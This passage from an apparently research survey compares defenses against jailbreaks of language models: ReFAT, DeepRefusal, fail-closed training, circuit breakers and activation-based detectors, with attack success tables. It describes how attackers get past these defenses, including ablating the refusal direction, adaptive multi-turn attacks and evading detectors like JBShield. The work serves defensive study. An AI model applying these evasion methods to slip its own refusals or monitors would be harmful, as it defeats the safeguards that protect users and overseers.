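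The evidence does not fully support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks share a universal mechanism of removing the refusal direction, because a push towards refusal might stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. The same caveat applies to Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors.

Their defense, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), simulates an attack inside the network:

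1. Every four training steps, compute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Remove it from the activations on a random share of the harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. Leave the activations alone on harmless requests, and train the model to answer them.

The finished model runs with nothing removed. The training data had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless ones that sound risky, but none of the four attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the original model, then for the model after plain refusal training on the same data, then for the model after ReFAT.

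| Attack | Llama 3-8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 27.1%, 28.3%, 13.3% | 63.5%, 57.5%, 16.6% | 61.4%, 54.7%, 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9%, 29.1%, 11.5% | 69.7%, 43.4%, 21.8% | 38.4%, 29.5%, 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1%, 1.5%, 0.9% | 77.4%, 50.1%, 28.5% | 13.0%, 11.8%, 6.5% |
| Handwritten prompts | 7.1%, 7.2%, 5.5% | 72.9%, 15.3%, 6.5% | 26.2%, 9.9%, 9.9% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3%, 50.8%, 10.4% | 85.6%, 70.0%, 21.1% | 92.8%, 44.2%, 18.8% |

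ReFAT did better than plain refusal training in 11 of 12 comparisons on attacks left out of training, and equally well in the other. This is prediction across attack families, which is better evidence for the explanation than the finding that known attacks resemble the loss of the refusal direction. The evidence is weaker for handwritten prompts, where plain refusal training accounts for most or all of the improvement in Mistral and Gemma.

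The defence had little effect on the models' usefulness. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one point, and Llama's score for conversation quality fell from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sounded risky, down from 92.4%, but plain refusal training had the same effect. Some suffixes still worked, often by making the model switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues suspected this happened because they had computed the direction from ordinary English requests.

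Xie and colleagues combined this idea with harmful openings in DeepRefusal. They removed a fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens, including tokens in the reply. On Llama 3-8B, removing the direction without using harmful openings cut CodeAttack's success rate from 58.8% under plain refusal training to 5.2%, but prefilling still succeeded 83.7% of the time and suffixes 50%. Using both reduced the success rates to 0.2% for CodeAttack, 0.4% for prefilling and 2% for suffixes. The two explanations therefore seem to describe different weaknesses, and suffixes seem to exploit both.

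The CodeAttack result is surprising because Chua and colleagues found little sign of harm or refusal in these prompts in a similar Llama model. Some usable signal must remain for the trained model to refuse them. But in Mistral, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, although the success rate fell to 8% for suffix attacks and 0.2% for prefilling. The explanation did not predict this failure on CodeAttack. Mistral had answered 36.7% of harmful requests without any attack, so it may not have had a good refusal direction to train against.

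Removing the direction more often also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When Xie and colleagues removed it at every opportunity, Llama 3 refused 49.5% of harmless requests that sounded risky. At the setting they chose, it refused 28.5%, compared with 20.0% when they used harmful openings alone. Its score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

The original ReFAT result is also in some doubt. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, removing the direction still jailbroke Llama 3 in 75.8% of cases. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of the comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) because the method had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

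### Giving a model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong describe current refusal as "fail-open", because a model complies when an attack disables one important direction. They wanted models to "fail closed", so that other mechanisms could still cause a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues had found several refusal directions in existing models. But removing one of them is often enough to jailbreak a model, so the others provide little backup.

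Coalson and Hong therefore trained backups one at a time. They found a direction that controls refusal, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. Then they looked for a new direction in the retrained model, removed both and trained again, for ten rounds. If q₁ to qₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far, the removal is

h′ = h − (q₁·h)q₁ − … − (qₖ·h)qₖ.

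This is the usual ablation when there is only one direction. The training used 5,000 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The table compares average success rates over six attacks for fail-closed training and latent adversarial training (LAT), which does not assume any particular explanation of refusal. LAT searches for changes to the activations that make the model give harmful answers, then trains the model to resist them.

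| Model | No defense | LAT | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Overall, 1.6% of attacks succeeded against fail-closed training and 2.1% against LAT, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). On Gemma 2-9B, an attack that disguises requests by rearranging their words succeeded 21.5% of the time against fail-closed training but never against LAT. Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage in usefulness, with its models answering 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for LAT. After fail-closed training, though, Llama 2 answered only 46% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 72%.

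Coalson and Hong also measured how much jailbreaks weaken the new directions in Llama 3-8B. Suffixes weakened each of the first five by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58%, but the next three by only 25% to 45%. The design was meant to prevent any attack from suppressing all five, and none did.

These surviving directions may not be why the model refuses. When the researchers removed all ten, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%, so something else must be able to cause refusals. Directions six to ten were also barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training produced mechanisms that no single direction captures. The defense worked as the principle of backups predicts, but the researchers can't yet identify most of the backups.

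*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) simulates jailbreaks without relying on a known refusal direction. It starts from the activations of refused requests, searches for ways a jailbreak might change them, and trains a steering method to push the changed activations back towards refusal. The method used no jailbreak examples, and most attack success rates were below 5% across three models and six attack families. These were all classic families, however, and HARC, the earlier defence that links harmfulness and refusal signals, had helped least against CodeAttack's disguised requests.

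### Blocking the harmful answer instead of the attack

However an attack gets past refusal, the model still has to produce the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the internal representation behind that answer doesn't depend on the attack, so a defence that disrupts that representation should work against attacks nobody has seen.

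They trained a copy of the model on two objectives. For harmful text, it minimizes

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's activation and h′ the copy's. This pushes h′ to a right angle with h, so the copy no longer enters the state that would produce the harmful answer. For harmless text, it minimizes the distance between h and h′, which keeps ordinary behavior intact. When the defense triggers, the model often produces gibberish.

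The results on Mistral 7B allow a useful comparison, because the researchers also tested a version whose training had targeted adversarial suffixes directly:

| Attack | Standard model | Trained against suffixes | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
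| Handwritten prompts | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |

Training against suffix attacks worked best on those attacks and gave much weaker protection against PAIR and prefilling. Circuit breakers protected against a wider range of attacks and barely changed the conversation quality score (7.60 before and 7.53 after). Cygnet, a further version built on Llama 3-8B, resisted every text attack in the study.

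These attacks were not entirely unseen, because Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using attacks from the same benchmark. Their defence, circuit breakers, also did worse in a later test against CodeAttack, which was not in that benchmark. Xie and colleagues found that CodeAttack still succeeded 45.7% of the time on Llama 3 and 42.1% on Llama 2, but only 15.4% on Mistral and 9.8% on Gemma.

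If training on a broad search for weaknesses works as well as a defense built on an explanation, the explanation may add little. On Llama 3, LAT, which uses a broad search, let through fewer suffixes than ReFAT, which is built on an explanation (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but more PAIR prompts (20.7% compared with 11.5%). The two differed much more in computation. By Yu and colleagues' count, ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary training and no extra backward passes, while LAT needs about 11 times as many of each. ReFAT's researchers already knew which direction attacks tend to suppress, so they didn't have to search for one.

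### Attackers who adapt

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested circuit breakers two months after they were made public, using experienced testers who attacked in conversation. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined. They succeeded on 70.4% against Cygnet, although no text attack in the original study had worked on it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) did no better, with success rates of 75.4% for the testers and 10.0% for the automated attacks.

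Li and colleagues caution against comparing these rates too closely, because the human testers could adjust to the model's replies while the automated attacks used a single turn. About 92% of the testers' successful conversations took more than one turn. But the ranking of the defenses also changed. Cygnet looked safer than the basic circuit breakers against automated attacks but was easier for people to break, so a defense's success against a standard set of old attacks doesn't reliably indicate whether it is stronger than another.

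Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, fitted their attacks to each of 12 defenses. An attacking model that learned from its failures got past circuit breakers on every request in the test. This is a serious problem for the original reasoning, because no prompt should have worked if every harmful answer depended on representations that the training had disrupted. Either the same answer can come from different representations, or the training examples covered too few of those representations. The success rate alone doesn't show which.

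Defenses that were not built on an explanation of refusal also failed in the same study. One, which adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time. The researchers tested the others on prompt injection. A model trained on known injection attacks had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test set, but an adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adapted attacks also got past three of four input filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a related contest, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in attacking every scenario. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against less sophisticated attackers.

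Defences that aren't based on explanations also fail against adaptive attackers, and such a failure doesn't prove an explanation wrong. ReFAT's account of how the four attacks in its test work could be right, and an attacker who knows about the defence could still find a fifth that works differently. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that future adaptive attacks might get past their defence. Coalson and Hong ran the suffix search, AutoDAN and PAIR directly against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts, but they kept the attacks' standard settings.

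Detectors that read a model's activations have had similar problems. JBShield, for example, blocks a prompt if the activations contain both a sign of harmful content and a sign of a jailbreak. The JBShield paper reported that suffix attacks on Llama 3-8B had a 0% success rate. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used knowledge of how the detector works to attack it, and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest setting. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the problem.

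The successful attacks left an unusual pattern in the activations, whose similarity to the refusal direction was inconsistent from layer to layer. Derya and Sunar built a new detector that measures this similarity at several layers and tokens and flags unusual combinations. Calibrating it requires only plain harmful and harmless requests. To evade it, an attacker has to suppress the refusal direction enough to jailbreak the model while keeping the whole pattern normal, and these aims conflict. Derya and Sunar's best attack on the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

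In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that tracking many layers works better than checking one signal. One detector compares activations with a single refusal vector. Attackers who knew its design jailbroke the model undetected 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector follows which known prompts an input most resembles from layer to layer. It used no jailbreak examples and still caught 85% of adapted attacks on Vicuna.

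They also sorted 19 earlier detectors by the two failure modes that Wei and colleagues described. They judged that 18 handle attacks based on competing objectives, but only 10 handle those based on mismatched generalization. This matches the trouble several defenses had with CodeAttack, and suggests that the two categories can help developers choose which attacks to test a defense against.

The success rates for both new detectors come from attacks designed by the detectors' own developers. JBShield's developers had also tested their detector against attacks aimed at it, and the 0% success rate they reported came from that test.
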